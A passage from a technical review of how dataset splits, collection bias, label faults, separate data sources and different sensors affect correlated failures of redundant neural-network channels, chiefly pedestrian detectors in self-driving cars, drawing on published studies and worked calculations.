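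The bit limit must be chosen carefully because it affects both how many copies an audit misses and how many false matches it returns. *Scoring, Not Learning* treated two images as copies if two different perceptual hashes each matched to within two bits. Relaxing the limit to four bits revealed 49 test images, 0.9 percent of the total, that still had a near-identical picture in training. In the brain-scan audit, a limit of six bits produced 8,922 candidate pairs, but a pixel comparison confirmed only 5,786.

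Software that links matches into chains may group A with C because both resemble B, even though A and C look different. An early version of the grouping in E-Waste-Bench merged 76,558 white-background product photographs this way. Lobandi and colleagues solved this by comparing each image only with the central image of a group. No hash reliably detects two shots of the same scene from different angles.

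Embeddings can find some near-duplicates because they depend more on an image's content than on its exact pixels, but the result depends on the threshold. Ramos and colleagues tested their threshold for near-identical images on unaltered copies and on copies they had rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured. It caught every unaltered copy but only 16 percent of the altered ones, so their counts for ImageNet and the other datasets are probably too low.

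A looser threshold would catch more copies but produce more false matches. Even the strict threshold wrongly matched up to about two in ten million pairs. A million images form about 500 billion pairs, so at that rate a search would return around 100,000 false matches. Datamodels found more of the neighbouring satellite images than embeddings did, but computing datamodels requires training hundreds of thousands of networks.

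Reviewing candidate pairs by hand, as Barz and Denzler's annotator did, can remove false matches but cannot find copies that the search missed. Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as a copy. After a manual review, Kisel and colleagues counted 269 ImageNet validation images with a near-duplicate in training, whereas the threshold that Ramos and colleagues used gives about 890.

Once the groups are known, the engineer assigns each whole group to one channel. This is safer than deleting all but one copy if the copies differ in useful ways, and the engineer does not have to choose which copy to keep. But it keeps together only the images that the search linked. After Lobandi and colleagues kept all groups together, they also removed training images from the same web page as a test image. Accuracy fell by another 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that pictures from one page resemble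 each other in ways the hash missed.

Researchers can use records of where images came from to find related images across a split without comparing pixels. In the brain-scan dataset, of the 305 test images that the researchers could match to a patient, 296 came from patients who also appeared in the training folder. They therefore combined patient numbers with groups of near-duplicates when they divided the training folder further.

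For driving data, the equivalent records are the drive, the place and the date. Splitting by drive can leave the same streets in both parts, as the original nuScenes split did, because several drives may pass through them. Splitting by place removes most of that overlap. In the new nuScenes split, only 1.1 percent of the test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, all near the borders between areas. Even with a split by place, people and vehicles that the fleet filmed in more than one area can appear in both parts. Splitting by date keeps one day's weather and parked cars in the same part but leaves the same streets in both.

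An engineer could require the two channels' training images to differ in both place and date, but this wastes data. If channel 1 gets the northern districts in spring and channel 2 the southern districts in autumn, neither can use the northern images from autumn or the southern images from spring. Both channels would still share the fleet's cameras and labelling rules, and no search for duplicates can remove that overlap.

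Keeping all frames of a place in the same part also makes the loss of training data more serious. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that training MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points on the split by place, which tests on new streets. Giving alternate frames to two channels therefore probably loses little accuracy on new streets, but adds little independence. Giving each channel half of the streets makes the training sets more different, but each network then learns from only half as many places.

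## Audits of collection bias that every part inherits

Even if an engineer keeps each group of near-duplicates in one part, both parts still come from the same collection and share its gaps. A *collection bias* is a systematic difference between the collected data and the world, caused by how, where or with what equipment someone gathered the data. For example, a driving dataset has a collection bias if the cars recorded only in summer, or if the labelling firm skipped people behind parked cars.

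### Why a random split copies the bias

A random split ignores what the images show, so each kind of image makes up about the same share of each part as of the whole dataset. Suppose 20,000 of a million driving images show streets at night. Each random half gets 10,000 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 70, so night images make up between 1.97 and 2.03 percent of each half in 95 percent of splits. If the car will do 20 percent of its driving at night, both halves underrepresent night driving by a factor of about ten.

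Anything missing from the dataset is missing from both halves. Suppose a car meets a person pushing a handcart on one journey in 10,000, the fleet never recorded such a person, and no network can detect one without having trained on an example. Suppose also that each of the two networks independently misses someone else on one journey in 1,000. Both networks would then miss someone else on one journey per million, but they would both miss a person with a handcart on 100 journeys per million. Dividing the images differently would not reduce the handcart failures. Real networks may detect some of these people, since a person with a handcart still looks a lot like other people.

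Larger samples helped with the people on crutches in the earlier example. More driving would likewise help with handcarts if the fleet's journeys were a fair sample of the traffic, but not if people used handcarts only in cities where the fleet never drives.

### How a driving fleet acquires its biases

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) lists four kinds of bias in image datasets, and each has an equivalent in a driving fleet.

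*Selection bias* comes from the choice of what to record, which for a fleet means the cities, seasons and hours in which it drives. *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that recording has to be repeated across countries, weather conditions and times of day, and that datasets get very little systematic design. Datasets differ in how much they cover. The Zenseact Open Dataset took two years to collect and covers several European countries, according to *XLM for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). TuSimple, a lane-detection dataset, contains only highways in daylight.

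Recording triggers and filtering rules also affect which scenes enter the dataset. A fleet that saves only the seconds around hard braking will have few pictures of people crossing calmly. If the software instead saves only images in which an existing detector found a person, labellers never see the people that detector misses, and both new channels may miss the same kinds of people.

*Capture bias* comes from the way the pictures are taken. If every car has the same camera at the same height behind the windscreen, all the images share its lens distortion, its glare and its view of small children close to the bonnet. *Label bias* arises because people define categories differently. For example, they may disagree about whether someone riding a scooter is a pedestrian.

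The fourth kind, *negative set bias*, is bias in the examples that don't contain the object. If the images without pedestrians contain hardly any statues or advertising posters, both channels may mistake these for people. When Torralba and Efros tested detectors for cars and people against backgrounds pooled from six datasets, performance fell by about 20 percent for three popular datasets.

A network trained on a narrow collection of images can fail on images from elsewhere. In *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network at Ford to find empty parking spaces, using daytime images of one car park in Dearborn, Michigan. Its F-measure, a score lowered by both missed spaces and false detections, was 91.4 percent on other images of that car park and 0 percent on images of a car park in Palo Alto, California. A lane detector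 trained on the TuSimple dataset scored 85.6 percent on that dataset but 3.2 percent on one with city streets, country roads and varied weather. Jaipuria and colleagues trained single networks, but two networks trained on separate halves of the Dearborn images would almost certainly both have failed in Palo Alto.

### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros looked for bias in image datasets by comparing the datasets with each other. They could not compare a dataset directly with the visual world, because the world would have to be represented by another dataset, which could also be biased. In their game, "Name That Dataset", a program is given one image and has to identify the dataset it came from. If all the datasets were fair samples of the same world, the program would do no better than chance.

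In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias", Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. When they repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images of five datasets, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The cars differed between datasets. For example, one dataset had more side views and another had many racing cars.

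Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and much larger collections that were meant to be diverse. They trained a network on a million images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both gathered from across the web), and it correctly named the source of 84.7 percent of new images. Guessing would give 33.3 percent, and twenty machine-learning researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4 percent.

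Liu and He also tried every combination of three out of six datasets. The network was more than 80 percent accurate on 16 of the 20 combinations. The four exceptions, at 63 to 72 percent, are the four that include both DataComp and LAION. The makers of both took their images from Common Crawl, a web archive, and filtered them in similar ways. Datasets from different makers can therefore share much of their bias.

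Liu and He's control experiment is the most relevant one for redundant channels. They drew three random subsets of YFCC, with no image in common, and trained a network to tell them apart as if they were three datasets. With small subsets, the network memorised the source of every training image but identified the source of only about 33 percent of new images, no better than guessing, because the random subsets had no regular differences. With 100,000 images per subset, it could not memorise the training images either.

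### What the classifiers recognise

Later studies disagree about what makes the datasets recognisable. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed some of the information from the images of YFCC, CC and DataComp and trained a new classifier on what was left. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) suspected that the classifiers relied on traces of image size, because the datasets' images differ in resolution and resizing them to a common format leaves faint patterns. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33.3 percent for every result in the table.

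| What the program received | Accuracy | Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full images | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Maps showing the type of object at each pixel | 69.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| One-sentence descriptions in words | 63.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Average colour only | 48.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Only the distortions left by resizing | 88.5–89.4% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
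| Content-based features, grouped without dataset labels | 47.0% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |

Saleknia and Sabokrou also showed their trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The classifiers assigned 75 to 83 percent of them to DataComp. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the game greatly overstates differences in content, because grouping images by content separates the datasets only a little better than guessing.

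However, the grouping is a weak test because it finds the largest divisions among the images, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, and two datasets can contain both kinds of scene in quite different proportions. A simple classifier trained with dataset labels on features from the same pretrained network was right 67 percent of the time. Resizing also does not easily explain the result for written descriptions. The datasets probably differ in both content and image format, and the game alone cannot separate their effects.

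### A test for two training sets

An engineer can run the same test on the training sets of two channels. The engineer sets aside some whole journeys, trains a classifier on the remaining images to tell part 1 from part 2, and measures its accuracy on the journeys set aside, using equally many images from each part. If a capable classifier does no better than 50 percent, the two parts share every bias it could have detected. Based on Liu and He's control, a random split should give this result.

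The test can miss small differences. For two parts of equal size, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest gap between the shares of the two parts that any one set of images can account for. If 10 percent of part 1 shows snow, part 2 shows none, and the parts are otherwise alike, TV is 0.1 and even a perfect classifier reaches only 55 percent. If one image in 10,000 in part 1 shows a handcart and none in part 2 does, the limit is 50.005 percent. With 10,000 test images, chance alone moves the accuracy by about half a percentage point, and by more if many of the images come from the same journey. The test would therefore overlook the handcarts, although they could matter a great deal for joint failures.

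A classifier's high accuracy at telling the parts apart doesn't show that networks trained on them will fail independently. If an engineer shrank and re-enlarged every image in part 2, a classifier could easily tell the parts apart, although both would still show the same streets in the same season and lack the same pedestrians. Saleknia and Sabokrou's results suggest that something similar happens by accident when two collections store their images differently.

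The test also doesn't measure how well either part represents real driving conditions. Two representative samples would be indistinguishable, and so would two halves of a dataset recorded on a single street. A result of 50 percent is a warning only when the engineer has other reasons to think the collection has gaps, which is a safe assumption for driving data. *In Rain or Shine* (2022) describes several popular driving datasets as biased by weather and lighting, among other factors.

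### Faults in the labels

A classifier that sees only images also cannot find faults in the labels, and a network can learn those faults. Nakkiran and Bansal, whose agreement property came up earlier, labeled the CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, then changed the label of 30 percent of the cats to "object". The labels did not identify which animals were cats, but a network trained until it fitted every training label misclassified roughly 30 percent of the cats in the test set, while other animals were largely unaffected.

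In a related experiment, the researchers relabelled one class as another at rates from 0 to 100 percent, and the network's errors on new images rose roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels. An ideal classifier would have ignored the wrong labels as long as they were in the minority.

Suppose an engineer splits such a dataset between two channels. Each part contains the same fault, so each network is wrong on about 30 percent of cats. Cats are a tenth of the images, so each network's overall error rate, ignoring all other errors, is p = 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent. If the two networks' errors are independent among cats, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.9 percent of all images. That is ten times the p² = 0.09 percent expected if their errors were independent across all images, and the failure correlation is 0.28.

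The factor of ten comes from the size of the class. If a fault affects a share s of the inputs and makes each network wrong on a share e of those, the joint failure rate is se². If the networks failed independently, the rate would be s²e², so joint failures are 1/s times as frequent as they would be under independence. For a fault that affects one pedestrian in 1,000, such as poor labelling of wheelchair users, that ratio is 1,000.

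In this example, the split still removes 70 percent of the failures a single network would have, because the wrong labels were scattered at random among the cats. If labellers had instead marked every cat seen from behind as an object, and these made up 30 percent of cats, both networks would fail on the same 3 percent of images.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that the effect disappears if training stops before the network has fitted all the labels, or if the network is too simple to tell cats from dogs. Stopping early may therefore protect both channels against scattered labelling mistakes without splitting the dataset. It wouldn't help against mistakes that follow a consistent rule, because a network can learn that rule as easily as a correct one.

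### Networks that recognised the hospital

Neural networks can learn to recognize where a medical image was collected. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained to name the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It could identify the hospital from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but also from most other regions of the image.

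The hospital was also a strong clue to the diagnosis, since 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images were labelled as showing pneumonia. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to one without. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

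A pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana, but that estimate is imprecise because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5 percent at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network relied more on the link between hospital and disease as that link grew stronger.

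Pooling these X-rays and splitting them at random would give both channels the same misleading clue. Both would probably do very well in tests on the pooled data and then make many of the same errors in Indiana, although Zech and colleagues did not count joint errors.

More recent work has found the same mechanism in ordinary photographs. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained image networks and could identify the camera's maker from their internal features more often than chance, even with 95 percent of the picture covered. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class a compression setting and varied how many of its images used it. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, networks relied more on compression traces. They became more accurate on test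 images with the same link and less accurate on the original test images.

In a driving fleet, such a link could arise if the cars with the newer camera did most of the city driving. Traces of that camera in an image would then correlate with pedestrians, and a random split would leave this correlation in both channels' training data. Changing the training can weaken networks' dependence on such traces. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly blurring images, altering their colours and turning some grey greatly reduced networks' sensitivity to both compression and camera settings.

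### Stratified and deliberately unequal parts

Instead of splitting at random, an engineer can use a *stratified* split, which gives each part the same proportion of every recorded condition, such as night, rain or city. This protects a channel from getting too few images of a rare condition, but it makes the parts more alike, so it does not make their biases differ.

Splitting the data by source does more to reduce shared bias than splitting it at random. If each channel is trained on X-rays from a different hospital, neither network can learn to use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia, because all its training images come from one hospital. Training each channel on images from a different camera model in a fleet would likewise keep the networks from learning to use the camera model as a clue to whether pedestrians are present.

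Unequal parts can also leave one channel very weak. In an invented example, two channels trained on random halves of the data each miss 1 percent of pedestrians at night, with a failure correlation of 0.5, so about 0.5 percent of pedestrians are missed by both. If channel 1 instead gets all the night images and channel 2 gets none, their miss rates change to 0.8 percent and 20 percent. Both channels then miss the same 0.16 percent of pedestrians if they fail independently, but 0.8 percent if channel 2 misses everyone channel 1 misses. Unequal parts can therefore make joint failures either rarer or more common than random halves would.

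The main limit is that engineers can divide the data only by differences that it contains and that someone has recorded or can recover from the images. Dividing the X-rays by hospital, for instance, leaves differences within each hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish with 100 percent accuracy between portable X-rays taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, against 32.8 percent in the emergency department). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

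Records of how an image was made are often missing. Stojnić and colleagues found camera settings for only about 40 million of the roughly two billion images in Re-LAION-2B. From these they deliberately selected a subset in which camera settings were less closely tied to content, but this reduced the association by only about a third, from 0.255 to 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. Existing records can also be wrong. In *deepPIC*, Jaipuria grouped images by appearance and found errors in the metadata of BDD100K, a large driving dataset. The same method can add missing labels, so an engineer may be able to recover the weather or the time of day from the images.

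No labelling can recover a condition that the fleet never met, such as snow if all its cars drove only in summer.

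## Comparisons with data from different collections, regions, fleets and sensors

An engineer whose fleet never drove in snow has to collect training images of snow or get them from someone else. As the theory showed, a second source can lower the failure correlation more than splitting one dataset can, if different inputs are hard for the networks trained on each source. Researchers have compared networks trained on different image collections, on data from different countries and hospitals, and on different views of one object, as well as language models built by different companies. Few of these comparisons change only the source, and some measure accuracy without counting joint failures.

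### Different image collections

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made the broadest comparison of collections in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They gathered 82 networks that classify ImageNet photographs and paired one of them, ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, with each of the others. For each pair, they measured the share of test images that exactly one network classified correctly. The main comparison includes only networks with 74 to 78 percent accuracy, so that differences in accuracy explain little of the result.

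Their measurements are enough to calculate the joint failure rate. If the networks have error rates ε₁ and ε₂, and exactly one of them is wrong on a share I of the images, then

joint failure rate = (ε₁ + ε₂ − I) / 2.

The table applies this to eight of the pairs, using 76.5 percent as ResNet-50's accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of the two networks' pooled answer, which is usually the more confident network's answer.

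| Network paired with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Its accuracy | ρ | Joint failure rate | Pooled accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 76.2% | 0.76 | 19.4% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 with softened labels | Training settings | 75.5% | 0.72 | 18.8% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 0.68 | 17.6% | 78.7% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 75.6% | 0.65 | 17.6% | 78.4% |
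| ViT-S/16 | Dataset (ImageNet-21k) | 77.9% | 0.65 | 16.6% | 79.7% |
| CLIP-S | Dataset and objective | 75.7% | 0.54 | 15.5% | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L | Dataset and objective | 76.6% | 0.40 | 12.8% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN | Dataset and objective | 75.5% | 0.37 | 12.5% | 83.4% |

A second ResNet-50 trained from different starting weights is also wrong on 83 percent of the images that the first gets wrong, while ALIGN is also wrong on 53 percent of them. Replacing the second ResNet-50 with ALIGN therefore removes about 35 percent of the joint failures. Splitting a dataset removed at most about 16 percent in the experiments described earlier, even on the most favourable reading. The errors of ResNet-50 and ALIGN are still far from independent, since independent errors would leave both networks wrong on 5.8 percent of all the images.

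These figures are approximate. The table implies that the number of images both networks misclassified falls by 20 percent between the reseeded pair and the pair with CLIP-S, but Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted those images and found a fall of 27 percent.

ALIGN's result cannot be attributed entirely to its separate data collection. ALIGN and CLIP learned to match web images with their captions, whereas ResNet-50 learned to choose among a fixed set of labels, and they trained on hundreds of times as many images as ResNet-50 did. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the pairs with the least similar errors tended to differ in both dataset and objective.

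Two other networks in the study help separate these influences. ViT-S/16 was trained with labels, as ResNet-50 was, but on ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection that the usual ImageNet images come from. Its correlation with ResNet-50 is 0.65. ViT-B/16, a related network trained only on the usual ImageNet images, has a correlation of about 0.60, so training on a larger dataset from the same source did not visibly reduce the correlation.

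BiT also learned from labels, but on JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. To test it without any training on ImageNet, the researchers translated its JFT categories into ImageNet's. Its correlation with ResNet-50 was only about 0.35, which suggests that training on a different collection can greatly reduce correlation even when both networks learn from labels. However, BiT classified only 65.6 percent of the images correctly, and some of its errors may come from translating the categories.

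### Sharing some of the data after all

The study also includes versions of CLIP-S, ALIGN and BiT partly trained on ImageNet. For CLIP-S and ALIGN, the researchers trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. For BiT, they used a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The next table compares the versions using ρ and the joint failure rate with ResNet-50, which were again calculated from the published figures.

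| Network | Accuracy without and with ImageNet training | ρ without and with | Joint failure rate without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-S | 63.3% → 75.7% | 0.40 → 0.54 | 16.8% → 15.5% |
| ALIGN | 75.5% → 84.7% | 0.37 → 0.48 | 12.5% → 11.0% |
| BiT | 65.6% → 82.9% | 0.35 → 0.52 | 15.2% → 12.4% |

Training on ImageNet, the dataset used for ResNet-50, made all three networks' failures more correlated with ResNet-50's, but it also reduced joint failures because the networks became more accurate. An engineer with two data sources may therefore get fewer joint failures by letting the channels share some data than by keeping the sources strictly apart. However, the test images also come from ImageNet, which biases the comparison towards sharing. A network trained on ImageNet learns how that dataset's images are typically framed and labelled, which would help less on a road that neither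 source covers.

A less accurate network trained on data from another source can still be useful when networks are pooled. CLIP-S without ImageNet training makes about 50 percent more errors than ResNet-50, yet pooling the two gives an accuracy of about 78 percent, slightly more than pooling two ResNet-50s. When only one of them is right, CLIP-S tends to be right about human-made objects and ResNet-50 about nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's data was collected separately, and they found no such division by subject when they changed only the architecture. In the theory's terms, the two sources seem to have different difficulty functions.

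### Why a drop in accuracy is not enough

Research on regions and hospitals usually asks how much accuracy a network loses away from the place where its training data came from. That says little about joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a classical result that gives the possible range. For channels with error rates p₁ and p₂,

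max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

If two channels have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, they could both be wrong on the same inputs anywhere from 0 to 5 percent of the time. If they failed independently, the figure would be 0.5 percent. When a study reports only the two error rates, readers cannot tell whether the second channel is nearly useless or excellent.

### Car detectors trained in different countries

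In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a car detector separately on each of five driving datasets and tested each version on all five. The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The table shows results for three of the datasets, which are enough to show the pattern, and gives the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for cars of moderate difficulty.

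| Training data | Tested on KITTI (Karlsruhe) | Tested on Waymo (Arizona and California) | Tested on nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 68.9 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 67.9 | 13.7 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 30.8 | 21.2 |

The German and American detectors each lose more than three quarters of their score when tested on the other country's data. Most of the loss comes from the size of the boxes they draw, so it is weak evidence that they have learned very different things and would seldom fail together. A detection counts only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is more than 70 percent of the space they cover together. American cars are larger, and a detector trained in Germany draws boxes that are too small for them. When Wang and colleagues gave the detected cars boxes of the correct size, the German detector's score on Waymo rose from 12.3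 to 63.0, and the American detector's score on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6.

They also relaxed the overlap requirement on KITTI. With a loose enough requirement, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI itself. Emergency braking depends more on detecting a car than on measuring its exact length, so for that purpose the large differences between the detectors mostly disappear, as does the apparent evidence that they fail on different inputs. The detectors may still miss different cars, but average scores cannot show whether they do.

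The nuScenes column represents driving in a place that neither the German nor the Waymo fleet recorded, and both detectors score poorly there. Two detectors trained on different sources are well protected against shared errors only where at least one source resembles the road, so an engineer who adds a second fleet should choose one that recorded roads like those the car will drive on.

Sharing a sensor further limits the benefit of separate training data. The detector trained on nuScenes scored higher on Waymo than on nuScenes, whose lidar has only 32 beams and so returns fewer points from each car. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more during testing than during training. If two channels in one car read the same lidar, a dirty or coarse lidar would hamper both, even if the channels were trained on data from fleets on different continents.

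Adapting the detectors to a new place could also make them more alike. Wang and colleagues showed that adapting the German detector with ten labelled Waymo scenes raised its score on Waymo data from 12.3 to 55.3. If an engineer adapted two channels with the same ten scenes, both would be trained on any labelling mistakes in those scenes.

The five datasets differ in country, weather, lidar and camera, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of the region. Wang and colleagues also did not count the cars that two detectors both missed, or train a pair of detectors on halves of one fleet's data. A study directly comparing a split of one fleet's data with the use of a second fleet's data would need to do both, train every detector on the same number of scenes, and test them on roads where the car will drive.

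### X-rays from different hospitals

Medical datasets from separate sources can differ more in their labels than in their images. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, tested chest X-ray networks across several datasets and traced poor results on new datasets to a shift in the labels. Two datasets may both have a label for pneumonia but differ in which patients would receive it.

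They also found that networks which all performed well could disagree with each other, while others agreed but performed poorly. The first result is encouraging for redundancy because, if two networks have the same error rate on a yes-or-no question, more disagreement means fewer joint failures, by the formula for disagreement given earlier. The second is worrying because two channels that agree on a wrong diagnosis give no warning.

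Label differences make both results harder to interpret. Suppose hospital A labels faint shadows as pneumonia and hospital B does not. Networks trained at the two hospitals will disagree about faint shadows, and a monitor that compares them will raise an alarm, even though each network has correctly learned its own hospital's rule. Counting joint failures requires a single definition of the right answer, and it may be that neither hospital's labels provide one. Driving fleets with different labelling rules would face the same problem.

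### Five views of one digit

A different sensor can supply information that is missing from the other channel's input, which extra training data cannot do. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated this with 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted into three-dimensional point clouds, with 10,000 digits for training and 2,000 for testing. They rotated each digit by five fixed angles, flattened every view into a picture and trained one network per angle.

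The mean correlation between the networks' failures was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that were given identical EMNIST letters. However, the views made the task much harder. The single-view networks classified 70 to 82 percent of the digits correctly, compared with about 91 percent of the letters for the EMNIST networks.

| | One network wrong, on average | All five wrong | Reduction |
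| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMNIST, same picture for all five | 9% | 4% | About 2-fold |
| 3D-MNIST, five views | 25% | 3% | About 8-fold |

The five views together were slightly more reliable than the five EMNIST networks, even though the individual views made far more errors. Their errors were still far from independent. If they had been independent, all five views would have been wrong on only about 0.1 percent of the digits.

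The eightfold reduction probably overstates what a second sensor would add to a good detector. A digit loses much of its shape when seen from some angles, and another view easily restores it. A second sensor would add less to a forward camera that already has a clear view of a pedestrian. The comparison is also between digits and letters, and between 10,000 training examples and 60,000. If two detectors each missed one pedestrian in a thousand and their misses had a correlation of 0.24, adding the second would reduce misses only about fourfold.

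The improvement also depends on how the system combines the networks' answers. At least three of the five networks were right on 82 percent of the digits, which is no better than the best single view. Adding the networks' class probabilities gave 89 percent accuracy. A system gets the full benefit only if it can act on a single correct channel, but it will also raise more false alarms.

Training the networks to disagree had helped a little on EMNIST but did not help here. With the strongest penalty, the mean correlation fell to 0.15, but the share of digits that all five networks got wrong rose from 3 to 12 percent.

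Separate sensors have one clear advantage over a partition, which is that no network has to give up examples. Each of the five networks trained on a view of every digit, and a car that records with a camera and a lidar at once can likewise train both channels on every journey. But both channels then have the same gaps in their training data, as they would after a random split.

### Camera, radar and lidar

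Real sensors differ from each other more than five views of a digit do. A camera records light and colour and works poorly in the dark. Lidar and radar measure distance using light and radio waves that they emit themselves, so they also work in the dark. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not apply directly to such different sensors, whose failures could be less correlated than those of the five views.

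Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built a safety case on this difference. Its True Redundancy design has one subsystem that perceives the road with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings, so an error in one does not automatically enter the other, as it could if a single network merged all the sensor data.

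The strength of this argument depends on the correlation between the subsystems' errors. Suppose each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 hours of driving. If the errors are independent, both subsystems fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01, this happens about once in a million hours, and with the digit experiment's correlation of 0.24, about once in 42,000 hours. The design can be worthwhile at any of these correlations, but multiplying the two failure rates is justified only if the errors are independent.

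Several shared conditions could keep the correlation above zero:

- **Weather.** Thick fog and heavy spray scatter both visible light and laser light. Radar copes better, but it gives a coarser picture, and a person returns a weaker signal than a car does.
- **Occlusion.** A van parked at the kerb can hide a child from every sensor on the approaching car.
- **Distance.** A far-off pedestrian covers few pixels in a camera image and reflects few laser pulses. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, even the lidar detector trained and tested on Waymo fell from a score of 87.2 for cars within 30 metres to 41.1 for cars at 50 to 70 metres.
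- **Labels.** If annotators mark people in the camera images and software copies the marks into the lidar data, a person they overlooked is unlabelled in both training sets.

Better labelling or a second fleet could reduce the last of these. The other three arise on the road, so training data from more sources would help only where it made a network better at using a poor signal. A sensor mounted elsewhere, such as at a junction, could see around the van and would share fewer errors with the car's own sensors than another camera behind the same windscreen would.

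### Language models from different companies

Two organisations can collect data separately and still end up with much the same content. For example, competing companies assemble their own training data for language models, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* points out that they all draw on large parts of the public internet.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on questions with four options, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often in the first group. In the second group, the difference was about 7 points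 after also adjusting for other features such as architecture. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the agreement.

Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Detectors bought from two suppliers could also share errors if both suppliers licensed the same dataset or built on the same pretrained network.

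These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues measured that directly. They gave false claims to 15 models from five families and trained simple classifiers (probes) to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. They counted a joint failure when the probes for both models classified a false claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the failure correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint failures fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint failures rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

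The lower correlation had so little effect partly because the error rates were high. Gorbett and colleagues calculate that correlation accounts for only about half of the joint failures, and the rest would occur even if the models failed independently. For pedestrian detectors that each miss one person in a thousand, almost all joint failures come from correlation, so the same fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about 28 percent of them. Gorbett and colleagues' result is a reason not to ignore accuracy, but lower correlation may still be valuable in a safety-critical system.

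Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found even smaller differences in correlation. For 15 models from nine developers, the mean correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2 percent) wrong, so no method that selects one of their answers could have solved those.

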